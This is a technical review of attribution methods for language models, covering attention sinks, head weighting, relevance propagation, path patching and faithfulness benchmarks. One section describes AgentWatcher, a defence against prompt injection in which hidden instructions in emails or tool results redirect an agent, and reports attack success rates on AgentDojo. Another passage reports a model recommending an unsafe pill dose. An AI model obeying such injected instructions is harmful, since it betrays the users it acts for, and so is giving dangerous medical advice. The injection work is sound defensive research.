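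One example shows why the choice of head matters. Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of a football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated text. Plain averaging did poorly on this model, but AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new model to many removals for each output. Weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the models' answers more than selecting passages by plain averaging did.

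AT2 did less well in the AttnTrace comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the plain averaging baseline on repeated instructions, with a precision of 0.86 to 0.95 against 0.72 to 0.81, but did worse on false texts, with 0.60 to 0.66 against 0.75 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that dispersion hurts AT2 and that the important heads vary by task. Dispersion alone can't explain the loss, because it affects the baseline too. Passage length may also matter, because AT2 sums attention over a passage's tokens, which favours long passages, while the baseline averages it. This made little difference for repeated instructions, where the documents were cut into equal blocks of 100 words, but retrieved texts can vary in length.

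### Sums, averages and peaks

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this length bias in models that take text, images, audio and video. They scored each passage, image or second of recording by the total attention it received in the last third of the layers. To check the scores, they hid the top-ranked pieces and measured how much more the response's log-probability fell than when they hid the same number of randomly chosen pieces. They call this difference lift.

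In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the summed scores for document excerpts correlated with excerpt length at 0.51, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out. Dividing the scores by length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60, and cut the lift from 0.348 to 0.224. Learning head weights from removals, as AT2 does, reduced the correlation to 0.08 without dividing by length.

Relying on the most attended positions can fail for video, where one second covers hundreds of positions that each receive little attention. Yan and colleagues credited each output token to its single most attended video position and counted the credits for each second. The resulting ranking agreed with human marks no better than chance. Summed attention did somewhat better, scoring 0.60 where chance is 0.50.

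Text can have the same problem. If every sentence of a review adds a little praise, averaging the top five tokens in each passage will miss most of the evidence. Summing suits evidence spread this thinly better than top-K averaging, which suits passages with a few telling tokens.

In some models, the choice of heads matters even more. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, summing late-layer attention gave a lift of 0.105 on documents, below the 0.248 from comparing the meaning of each excerpt with the response. Learned head weights raised the lift to 0.432, close to leave-one-out's 0.451. About four-fifths of the learned weight was on heads outside the late layers, so the model's attention contained the information, but equal weighting of the late layers did not capture it.

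### Using delimiters as pointers

If attention falls mainly on delimiters, we can use those delimiters to find the text nearby. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) do this in *AgentWatcher* to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. They argue that models gather information about a segment at heavily attended tokens such as full stops. They call these sink tokens, but they are storage tokens if they do hold that information.

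AgentWatcher averages the attention from the agent's action to each context token over all heads and layers. It then finds the ten-token window with the highest average and keeps that window along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three stretches that don't overlap, which total 630 tokens. A second model uses a list of written rules to decide whether they contain an injection.

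In a causal model, a full stop can carry information only from the text before it, so it makes sense to keep more text before the window than after it. The method also avoids splitting the context into fixed passages, which can cut an instruction in half.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, two kinds of attack each succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. AgentWatcher reduced these rates to 1% and 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in an ablation that compares ways of choosing what the second model reads. The results for the code and report datasets are for direct attacks.

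| What the second model reads | AgentDojo, two attacks | Long code files | Long government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defence) | 22%, 22% | 32% | 86% |
| The whole context | 1%, 0% | 10% | 6% |
| Fixed passages chosen by average attention | 0%, 0% | 11% | 18% |
| AgentWatcher's three stretches | 1%, 0% | 3% | 6% |

On AgentDojo, the second model did just as well when it read everything, so the security gain there came from that model and its rules. Selecting text helped on long code files but made no difference on the reports. On the reports, choosing fixed passages by average attention did worse than reading everything, probably because it discarded parts of some malicious instructions.

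These results don't show that delimiters make good pointers, because AgentWatcher differs from the fixed-passage method in both how it scores tokens and how it cuts the text. It also never checks whether the tokens it finds are delimiters. An idle sink could take up one of the three windows, which may partly explain why adding windows made the defence noticeably stronger.

### Filtering out formatting tokens

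*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) takes the opposite approach and discards attention to formatting tokens. Mutisya and Mugane studied NLLB-200, a translation model in which one network reads the source sentence in both directions and a second attends to it while writing the translation. For English sentences translated into four African languages, 78% to 87% of the second network's attention to the source fell on special tokens, mainly the end-of-sequence token. Punctuation received 2.5% to 3.4%, and ordinary words 9% to 17%. Their filter sets attention to special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero, then scales up the rest within each head so that it sums to one.

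After filtering, a measure that Mutisya and Mugane call similarity rose from 36.7% to 70.7%. This measure compares attention with a perfectly even spread over the tokens, so removing almost any dominant token would raise it, whether that token was idle or informative. Mutisya and Mugane didn't test whether the discarded tokens affected the translation. The end-of-sequence token could hold a summary of the sentence, because the network that computes its representation has no causal mask.

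The comparisons between languages after filtering are also doubtful. The reported entropies, which measure how widely attention spreads, are 6.50 to 6.89 bits, but the source sentences average 22.4 tokens, so the average entropy can't exceed about 4.5 bits.

Scaling up each head separately can also hide the evidence. Suppose one head is nearly idle and another is active:

| | Sink | Word A | Word B |
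|---|---|---|---|
| Idle head | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Active head | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average before filtering | 0.495 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Average after filtering and scaling each head | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The filter turns the idle head's tiny weights into 0.60 and 0.40, which cancels the active head's preference for word B. To avoid this, we can drop the sink's weight and leave the others unchanged, or scale them only after averaging over heads. An experiment on Mistral-7B in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* supports not rescaling each head separately. In the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over its last 64 positions did more damage than switching the head off.

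*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) filters more selectively, leaving chat-template tokens out of its scores but keeping punctuation because punctuation may reflect the model's reasoning. It perturbs the other tokens and holds the template tokens fixed, so evidence stored in the template tokens can still affect the output. An attention method that ignores the same tokens would lose that evidence.

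Attention to a formatting token can be necessary for finding the text that mattered, even when the token itself isn't that text. In the restaurant review, a late head gave the comma 0.60 of its attention and "superb" 0.05. A word-level filter would keep only the 0.05. If we score the whole clause, including its comma, the clause gets credit for both. This may be one reason AttnTrace works well on passages even when the attention falls on full stops. However, a full stop can also hold information from an earlier passage, and the passage containing the full stop would then get credit that belongs to the earlier one.

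Keeping an idle token causes the opposite error. Suppose an irrelevant passage has one idle full stop with a weight of 0.15, while its other tokens have weights of 0.001 each. The average of its five highest weights is 0.031, higher than the 0.02 of the decisive passage in the earlier example. Averaging all the tokens would also rank the irrelevant passage first. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector would reduce this error if the idle token's vector is short.

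Filtering by token identity is therefore safe only when something else tells us that the token holds no evidence:

| Formatting token | What to do with its attention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BOS token or fixed opening in a causal model | Drop it | Its activation is the same for every prompt |
| Delimiter within or after the evidence | Credit the text before it, unless a value swap shows that it is idle | It may be a storage token |
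| Chat-template token after the user's message | Trace it back to earlier tokens | It may hold evidence from anywhere in the message |
| End-of-sequence token in a model that reads both ways | Test it before dropping it | It can attend to the whole text |

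## Tracing gradients and relevance through intermediate tokens

When attention falls on a comma or a chat-template token that may store evidence, gradients and relevance propagation can trace that evidence back to the words it came from without deleting any text. The trace can also stop at the formatting token, depending on the layer where we read the scores and how the method treats attention.

### Three ways to divide up an output

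Gradient times input multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. For an output F, the score of input i is

xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

A token's embedding is a vector, so we do this for every entry and add up the results.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradient along the way:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

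Integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the input x and on the baseline x′. Gradient times input scores don't always do this. If F = x₁ × x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, gradient times input gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12, although the output is 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each input 3. Integrated gradients also works better with repeated evidence, where the gradient can be zero for every copy.

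Researchers first developed relevance propagation to find which pixels mattered to an image classifier. It passes the output score backward through the network while keeping the total constant. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) calls this constraint the conservation principle.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that relevance propagation in a transformer can be computed as gradient times input with a modified backward pass. One modification, the half rule, halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals, so the scores of 6 and 6 above become 3 and 3. Arora, Wu and colleagues prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the scores then add up to the output if we also treat the attention weights and a few other nonlinear steps as constants. Their method needs one backward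 pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

The sum rule is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can't show that the credit went to the right tokens. A method that assigned the entire output to BOS would also satisfy it.

### Stopping at the comma or passing through it

Suppose a comma's activation c combines signals from two earlier words, a and b, and the model computes its output y from the comma alone:

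c = 0.9a + 0.6b

y = 2c

If a and b are both 1, then c = 1.5 and y = 3.0. Gradient times input gives different scores at different layers:

| Where we read the scores | Word a | Word b | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 |
| Input | 1 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0 |

Both rows satisfy the sum rule. They show the same 3.0 at two stages, so adding them would count it twice. The comma scores zero at the input only because the example leaves out the comma's own embedding, which would contribute something in a real model.

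Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and relevance propagation give the same numbers here, because every step is linear. All three methods trace the output only as far as the comma if we compute them at the middle layer, but they reach the tokens that feed into the comma if we carry them back to the embeddings. An attention map of the last step always stops at the comma.

To see the route as well as its endpoints, we need a score for each connection. Arora and colleagues calculate it by multiplying an activation's score by the share of that activation that came from one source. For example, word a supplied 0.9 of the comma's activation of 1.5, or 60%. The comma's score is 3.0, so the connection from word a to the comma scores 60% of that, or 1.8.

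To continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", Llama 3.1 8B must keep track of "secretaries" being plural. Arora and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that encode the noun's number both at "secretaries" and at the next word, "near". One neuron, which responds to plural nouns in several languages, scored 0.112 at "secretaries" and 0.039 at "near". A map of these middle-layer scores would give some of the credit to "near", even though that word is the same in the singular and plural sentences.

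### What a fixed attention pattern leaves out

Holding the attention weights constant makes the sum rule much easier to satisfy. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed this after finding that gradient times input broke conservation in attention heads and normalization layers. The paper notes that the query then receives no relevance, and the same applies to the keys. The resulting graph therefore shows what each head moved, but not why it attended to the tokens it did.

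*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". A graph that holds the attention weights fixed traces this answer to the first "Sally", which is correct but doesn't explain how the model found that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. The important step, choosing option B, happens in the attention weights.

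One response is to propagate relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two versions of relevance propagation. CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, while AttnLRP divides the relevance between the values and the attention weights, then propagates the weights' share back through softmax to the queries and keys.

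AttnLRP can therefore credit a word that redirected attention, but it sacrifices the sum rule. In image transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP retained only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. Its softmax rule shows how relevance can disappear. If position i has raw score xᵢ and weight sᵢ, and relevance Rᵢ reaches that weight, the rule passes back

xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × sum of all R)

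Suppose two positions each have a raw score of 1, and so a weight of 0.5. If the first weight receives a relevance of 1 and the second receives none, the rule passes back +0.5 to the first position and −0.5 to the second, so the total falls from 1 to 0. If both raw scores were 0, the weights would be the same, but both positions would get zero relevance. Adding the same constant to both raw scores can therefore change the relevance without changing the model's output.

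Kamath and colleagues keep the fixed-attention graph and explain the attention separately. A raw attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so they split the activations that produce the query and key into features, components that represent recognisable ideas. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features. To find which heads need explaining, they also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

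For "Aunt Sally", this revealed two steps. First, heads copied information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally", so the activation there marked it as an aunt's name. Later heads at the second "Aunt" then attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The first "Aunt" therefore mattered because it helped a later head attend to "Sally". An attribution method that treats attention as fixed would miss this contribution.

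The method explains raw attention scores, but each attention weight also depends on all the other scores through softmax. Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for the reasons a head did not attend elsewhere. Their approach also depends on a trained set of features, which reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

Others have pursued the same idea. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides raw attention scores among features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals, written to and read from tokens, that explain why an attention head attends where it does.

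### Why so much credit goes to BOS

Tracing back to the input can also produce scores that are hard to use. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces outputs to groups of neurons and describes each group in words. To do this, it must identify which input tokens caused a neuron to activate. They tested 128 random feed-forward neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the 128-token web passages that activated each neuron most strongly.

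In later layers, BOS received most of the attribution. Arora and colleagues suspect this is related to attention sinks and exclude BOS from all their input scores. Among the remaining tokens, the eight nearest preceding ones explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. This is a problem for the common practice of describing a neuron by the words around where it fires, because a neuron that fires at a comma in layer 20, for example, may be responding to something much earlier in the text.

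Excluding BOS from the scores makes sense if we want to know which words mattered, since BOS contains no evidence. But ADAG holds the attention weights fixed, so a word that made a head attend less to BOS gets no attribution for that effect, and excluding BOS doesn't correct this.

In ADAG's most practical test, Arora and colleagues used a prompt that sometimes led the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. They switched groups of neurons off or doubled their activations, and sampled 50 responses each time. With no intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful. Doubling a group that responded to the word "ridiculous" raised this to 90%, and switching it off lowered it to 12%. Switching off another group, concentrated at the final token, reduced harmful responses to zero, but they think this group supports instruction-following in general. A large effect at the last template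 token can therefore come from neurons that the model needs for any request, and may reveal little about the content of a particular request.

### Tracing errors on ordinary benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate why models make mistakes. For each failure, they identified the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led back toward a correct answer. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

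The experiments used mainly small Qwen3 models on instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and code. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures yielded a usable pair of tokens, so the results apply to errors that begin at one identifiable point.

In one example, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction clearly counted against this mistake in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. For most failures outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues could see a plausible cause like this in the input scores.

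Tracing relevance through every layer still left many of the mathematical failures unexplained. In one of them, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and then preferred 0 to 1 as the next digit. A graph of tokens can show where the numbers came from, but not how the model did the calculation.

Whether a graph explains a failure is also partly a matter of judgment. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematical ones and 47% of the coding ones. After discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding cases.

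For 23 failures that the input scores did not explain, Tan and colleagues divided the relevance at the predicting position in each layer into a part from BOS, a part from other tokens, and a remainder they called self bias. Excluding BOS, self bias made up about 73% of the relevance in early layers and about half after that. The share from other tokens peaked at about 51% in the middle layers. The part from BOS grew from about 0.15 times the other two parts combined in early layers to about 0.3 times in deeper ones.

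The name "self bias" is misleading because the remainder includes everything the predicting position already held from earlier layers, some of which came from other tokens. In the restaurant review, once the praise has reached the final position, this method would count it as self bias in every later layer. The graph also drops weak connections, and their relevance would end up in the remainder.

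The published numbers are also inconsistent in one mathematical case. For the smallest model, the three parts of the total, averaged over layers, are −0.145 for BOS, 0.246 for other tokens and 0.118 for the remainder. By definition they should add up to the reported total of 0.693, but they add up to 0.219. I would therefore trust the broad trend across layers more than the exact proportions.

In another failure on a math problem, most of the relevance came from BOS and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. Tan and colleagues conclude that a built-in preference overrode the evidence. That is possible, but AttnLRP also assigns relevance to BOS for attracting attention that might otherwise have gone to the reasoning. We could check by changing the numbers in the problem, since a built-in preference should give BOS similar relevance each time.

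### What happens to the sum when we drop BOS

Tan and colleagues leave BOS and other special tokens out when they rescale their scores, dividing the rest by the largest remaining absolute value. This makes a heatmap easier to read, but the scores no longer add up to the output. Here are two invented prompts with the same total:

| | BOS | "superb" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
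| Second prompt | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Either prompt after dropping BOS and rescaling | – | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The two heatmaps are identical, although the words contributed 2 out of 10 in the first prompt and 8 out of 10 in the second. Rescaling the remaining scores to add up to 10 doesn't help, because "superb" then gets 7.5 in both. Rescaling can also reverse the signs. If BOS scores 12, "superb" 3 and "but" −5, the two words add up to −2, so we would have to multiply their scores by −5 to reach 10, which would give "superb" a score of −15.

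Dropping BOS and dividing the remaining scores by a positive number doesn't change how words rank within a prompt. But when comparing prompts or models, we should keep the original units and report the BOS score separately.

With integrated gradients, a cleaner solution is to replace the all-zero baseline with a neutral review that has the same number of tokens and the same formatting tokens in the same positions. Since xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero wherever the two prompts match, BOS and the commas score exactly zero at the input. The scores of the remaining words add up to the difference between the two outputs, apart from the error of averaging over a limited number of steps. At a middle layer, the comma's activation can still differ between the prompts, so we can detect evidence stored there.

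This works best when several words differ. If "superb" is the only word we change, it gets all the credit automatically.

### Recovering the route

In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed two early methods for tracing attention through several layers. Attention rollout averages the attention weights across the heads in each layer, adds a fixed weight for the part of its own activation that each position keeps, and multiplies the results across layers. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from each input token to the output. In the restaurant review, multiplying the weights without counting what each position keeps gave "superb" a score of 0.53. Attention flow gives it 0.65, because the narrowest pipe on the route through the comma has a capacity of 0.60 and the direct pipe adds 0.05.

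Both methods trace credit through the comma, but they ignore the value vectors, so attention sinks distort them badly. Suppose every position puts 60% of its attention on BOS in every layer, and rollout gives half the weight to the residual connection. Each layer then moves 30% of the remaining credit to BOS, which keeps it because BOS attends only to itself. After ten layers, BOS has 97% of the credit.

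Blocking an attention edge tests a connection directly. We prevent one position from attending to another in chosen layers, usually by setting the raw attention score to minus infinity, and run the model again. If the comma carries the praise from "superb" to the final position, blocking either the comma's attention to "superb" or the final position's attention to the comma should weaken the answer. But softmax redistributes the blocked weight. When the final position can no longer attend to the comma, its attention to "superb" rises from 0.05 to 0.125, which strengthens the direct route.

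Path patching avoids this redistribution when we apply it to the values. We run the model on two contrasting prompts, then rerun the first with one component reading a single input from the second run, while everything else reads its original input. Activation patching at the comma would change what every later component reads there, whereas path patching can change it for only one head.

Adding a direct connection from a to the output in the earlier example shows how this separates routes. The output is now y = 2c + 0.5a, which equals 3.5 when a = b = 1. If a is −1 in the contrasting prompt, patching only the route through the comma lowers the output by 3.6, and patching only the direct route lowers it by 1.0. Gradient times input at the embeddings combines the two routes into a single score of 2.3 for a.

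Path patching needs a suitable contrasting prompt and a separate test for each connection. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, which traces routes from a single run. At each attention head, UNPACK sends a third of the credit back through the values, a third through the keys and a third through the queries.

A test of UNPACK used a mechanism that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small with path patching. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model predicts "Alice". Some heads detect that "Bob" has appeared twice. Suppression heads use this to change the queries of the heads that copy names, so that the copying heads avoid "Bob". Across three known connections of this kind, UNPACK found the expected heads in at least 95% of tests. The suppression heads ranked first among the inputs to the copying heads' queries,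 but only tenth among the inputs to their keys.

Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly this suppression appeared in the token scores. They compared the credit the second "Bob" received for predicting "Bob" with the credit a name received when nothing was repeated. On a scale where 1 means suppression completely cancelled the copying, CP-LRP scored 0.67, AttnLRP 0.89 and UNPACK 1.09. There is no known correct value, so the highest score is not necessarily the best. CP-LRP holds attention fixed, but it still detects some suppression because the attention weights it uses already reflect that the heads attended less to "Bob". It gives no credit to whatever caused them to do so.

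UNPACK also has arbitrary elements. It gives the queries, keys and values a third of the credit each, regardless of how much each mattered. It also limits the scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which weakens the sum rule. If two inputs contribute +5 and −4, exact shares of the net contribution of 1 would be +5 and −4. UNPACK reduces them to about 0.69 and −0.56, so only 0.14 of the credit continues backward.

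The method also gave components in the first layer high credit on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues ran similar prompts with three different names, the credit to the known components fell sharply, while the credit to the first layer barely changed. Only this comparison showed that the first-layer components acted like a constant. So a method that traces routes from a single run may still need a second prompt to separate evidence from components that contribute about the same amount regardless of the evidence.

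### When backup components hide a route

A model may have used a connection even if blocking it has no effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how this can happen within a single attention head. Suppose "superb" and the comma each carry a positive signal of 1 and receive weights of 0.45, while a third token carries no signal and receives 0.10. The head's output is 0.90. If we block the comma, the weight on "superb" rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, so the output falls by only 0.08. If we block both, it falls to zero. The gradient is also misleading, because a small change in either token's raw score mostly shifts weight between the two.

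When one head is altered, other heads can also compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing the drop in the output logit with the drop in the altered head's own contribution. If the head's contribution drops by 2.0 but the logit drops by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. The paper found self-repair across several models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied widely between cases.

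Kamath and colleagues encountered the same problem with "Aunt Sally". They had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change its answer. They suspect that later heads were compensating. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

It therefore helps to block a connection twice, first letting the rest of the model adjust and then holding the other attention patterns at their original values:

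| Rest of the model adjusts | Other attention patterns frozen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model used this route and could not fully replace it |
| No change | Answer changes | The model used this route but had a backup |
| Answer changes | No change | Blocking the route disrupted attention elsewhere |
| No change | No change | This route contributed little, or another active route was enough |

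In the last case, we should also block groups of possible routes together, just as we would remove every copy of a repeated fact.

Gradient-based shortcuts for patching have a different weakness. When one position already has nearly all of a head's attention, a small change to its raw score barely affects the attention weights, but a large change can affect them a lot. If two positions score 6 and 0, the first gets 99.8% of the weight. Based on the gradient, lowering its score by 8 should reduce that weight by about 2 percentage points, but it actually falls to 12%. *AtP* (2024) corrects this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

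## Checking an attribution against known evidence

Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same output, so we need to check which scores reflect how the model produced it. An attribution is faithful if the high-scoring text influenced the output, and plausible if a reader would agree that the text supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish sources that influence a statement from sources that merely support it.

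A citation can be plausible but unfaithful if the model generates an answer first and then finds a passage that matches. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. Its test adds a statement from a model's answer to other documents, including random ones, and checks whether the model now cites them. The test isn't conclusive, because the altered documents support the answer and the model may have used them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and judged about one in seven citations unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

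Asking the model which document mattered most doesn't solve the problem. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. The model's choice matched the leave-one-out result on only 26% of 200 questions. Some mismatches may come from a weakness in leave-one-out, whose ranking is nearly arbitrary when several documents agree.

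### Two measures based on removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate AT2, their method of learning which attention heads to trust, with two measures. The top-k log-probability drop tests the highest scores:

log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the k highest-scoring pieces)

Suppose an output has probability 0.80. If removing the five pieces of context that one method ranks highest lowers this to 0.05, the top-5 drop is log(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77. If removing another method's top five lowers it only to 0.60, the drop is 0.29, so the first method found more influential text. But if the context has six copies of the decisive fact, removing any five may have almost no effect, and even a perfect ranking would score badly. The number of pieces removed, k, must therefore be at least the number of copies.

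The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores together. We remove random sets of pieces, add up the scores of the pieces that remain, and check whether higher totals go with higher probabilities of the original output. The measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the two rankings. For example, let sentences A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0:

| Sentences kept | Total score | Probability of the output |
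|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 |

The rankings differ only in the middle two rows, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

Repeated evidence also limits this measure. If either of two copies is enough to produce the output, the output is lost only when both are removed. When the four combinations of keeping and removing the copies are equally common, no pair of scores can reach a correlation above 0.82. Leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero, so the summed scores never vary and the correlation is undefined.

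### Comparing with random groups

Removing almost anything can damage the input, so a large drop doesn't prove that a method found the right text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares the top-scored tokens with 50 random groups of the same size.

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty review with 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the pair retains (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. If the pair beats 46 of the 50 random groups, its win rate is 92%. Basu and Chakraborty call this strong faithfulness, but their formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or about 0.10. A 92% win rate on one example could still be luck, so we should test many examples.

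Researchers tested averaged attention and gradients on seven models and four datasets. When they deleted the low-scoring tokens, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of method, model and dataset. Sixteen of the 18 were between 40% and 50%, so most of these explanations were only slightly worse than random. A raw score would not have shown even this small difference.

The result also depends on how we remove text. In the film example, replacing the other words with random ones instead of deleting them cut the retained signal to 39% and the win rate to 68%. For attention in Llama-3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, it was 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement, so neither deletion nor replacement is always stricter.

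Both kinds of removal produce text unlike anything in the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to removal methods in general. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text can also trigger a refusal, which would make the original answer less likely even if the removed text contained no evidence.

Comparing an attribution with the words people marked as important can't replace these tests. Basu and Chakraborty detected no correlation between a method's win rate and its overlap with those words. They had about 400 examples per model, enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 but not a much weaker one.

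### What happens when a benchmark marks one location

Many benchmarks mark one location as the correct evidence and count every other location as wrong. Yuan and colleagues examined how this affects questions about long PDFs that state the same fact more than once.

The researchers broke each reference answer into the facts it required. Claude, a language model, then looked for copies of each fact in the whole document by searching for text and numbers and reading likely passages and pages. A strict copy had to give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" was only a loose copy of 33%. In one document, a chart on page 7 shows that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The text on that page repeats the figure, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34.

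The estimate that 19.5% of questions have a strict copy outside the marked location comes from 154 questions. Two people independently rechecked 15 of the questions with copies and 15 of those without. They confirmed all 15 copies, and both found copies in two of the questions that supposedly had none. Correcting for these misses raises the estimate to 30–33%, although 15 questions are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Copies were most common in financial reports (54% of questions) and rare in tutorial slides (4%).

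For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls that seemed to appear in only one place. They gave each model six pages, including the marked page and any copy. They covered either the marked location or every known copy with grey boxes, and asked the question again. The text-only model saw a placeholder instead of the boxes. The table shows the percentage of questions each model still answered correctly after masking, out of those it had answered correctly before.

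| Model | Facts with copies: marked location hidden | Facts with copies: all hidden | Correct after the first mask, wrong after the second | Controls: marked location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 | 55 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 | 46 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 | 41 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76 | 20 | 56 | 11 |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, hiding just the marked location made the fact look unnecessary, but hiding every known copy made the answer fail. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the page can't explain the difference.

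The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. Yuan and colleagues had also decided in advance that at most 20% of the controls should survive masking, excluding questions the model could answer without the document. InternVL3 exceeded this limit at 20.4%, as did GPT-6.1 Sol at 28.4%. In most of the surviving controls, the fact was still available, for example in a picture that the text search had missed. This incomplete masking probably makes the main effect look smaller, because an answer that survives both masks doesn't count toward it.

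Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which fits scores to random removals, on the text-only model with 128 runs per answer. In the controls, the marked block had an average score of 32.8 and an average best rank of 2.7. When the fact had copies, the marked block's average score fell to 10.1 and its average best rank worsened to 13.0. The scores of all the copies together came to 30.6, close to the single block's score in the controls. ContextCite therefore detected the fact's influence but divided the score among the copies. Individual rankings were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.46 between the rankings from 64 and 128 runs, so the averages are more reliable than any one ranking.

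### How filtering hides the problem

A benchmark can exclude repeated evidence before anyone tests a method on it. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) hides each text block, table or picture on a page in turn and measures the rise in the log of the answer's perplexity. It treats the element with the largest rise as the correct location, and discards the question if that rise is below 0.1 or exceeds the second-largest by less than 0.1.

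Suppose hiding the only statement of a fact raises the measure by 0.9. If the page states the fact twice, hiding either statement might raise the measure by only 0.05, and the filter would discard the question. De Grandis and colleagues intend this because they want each answer to have one clear location.

Yuan and colleagues compared the benchmark with 145 questions they had already examined. The benchmark had kept 78 of the 115 questions without copies (68%) but only 11 of the 30 with copies (37%). Questions with copies therefore fell from 21% of the set to 12%. The gap appeared for every type of evidence, but without the filtering logs we can't be sure that the filter caused it. A copy on another page couldn't have affected the filter directly, because the filter processes one page at a time. However, facts with copies elsewhere were more likely to have their key words or numbers repeated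 on the marked page (50% compared with 16%).

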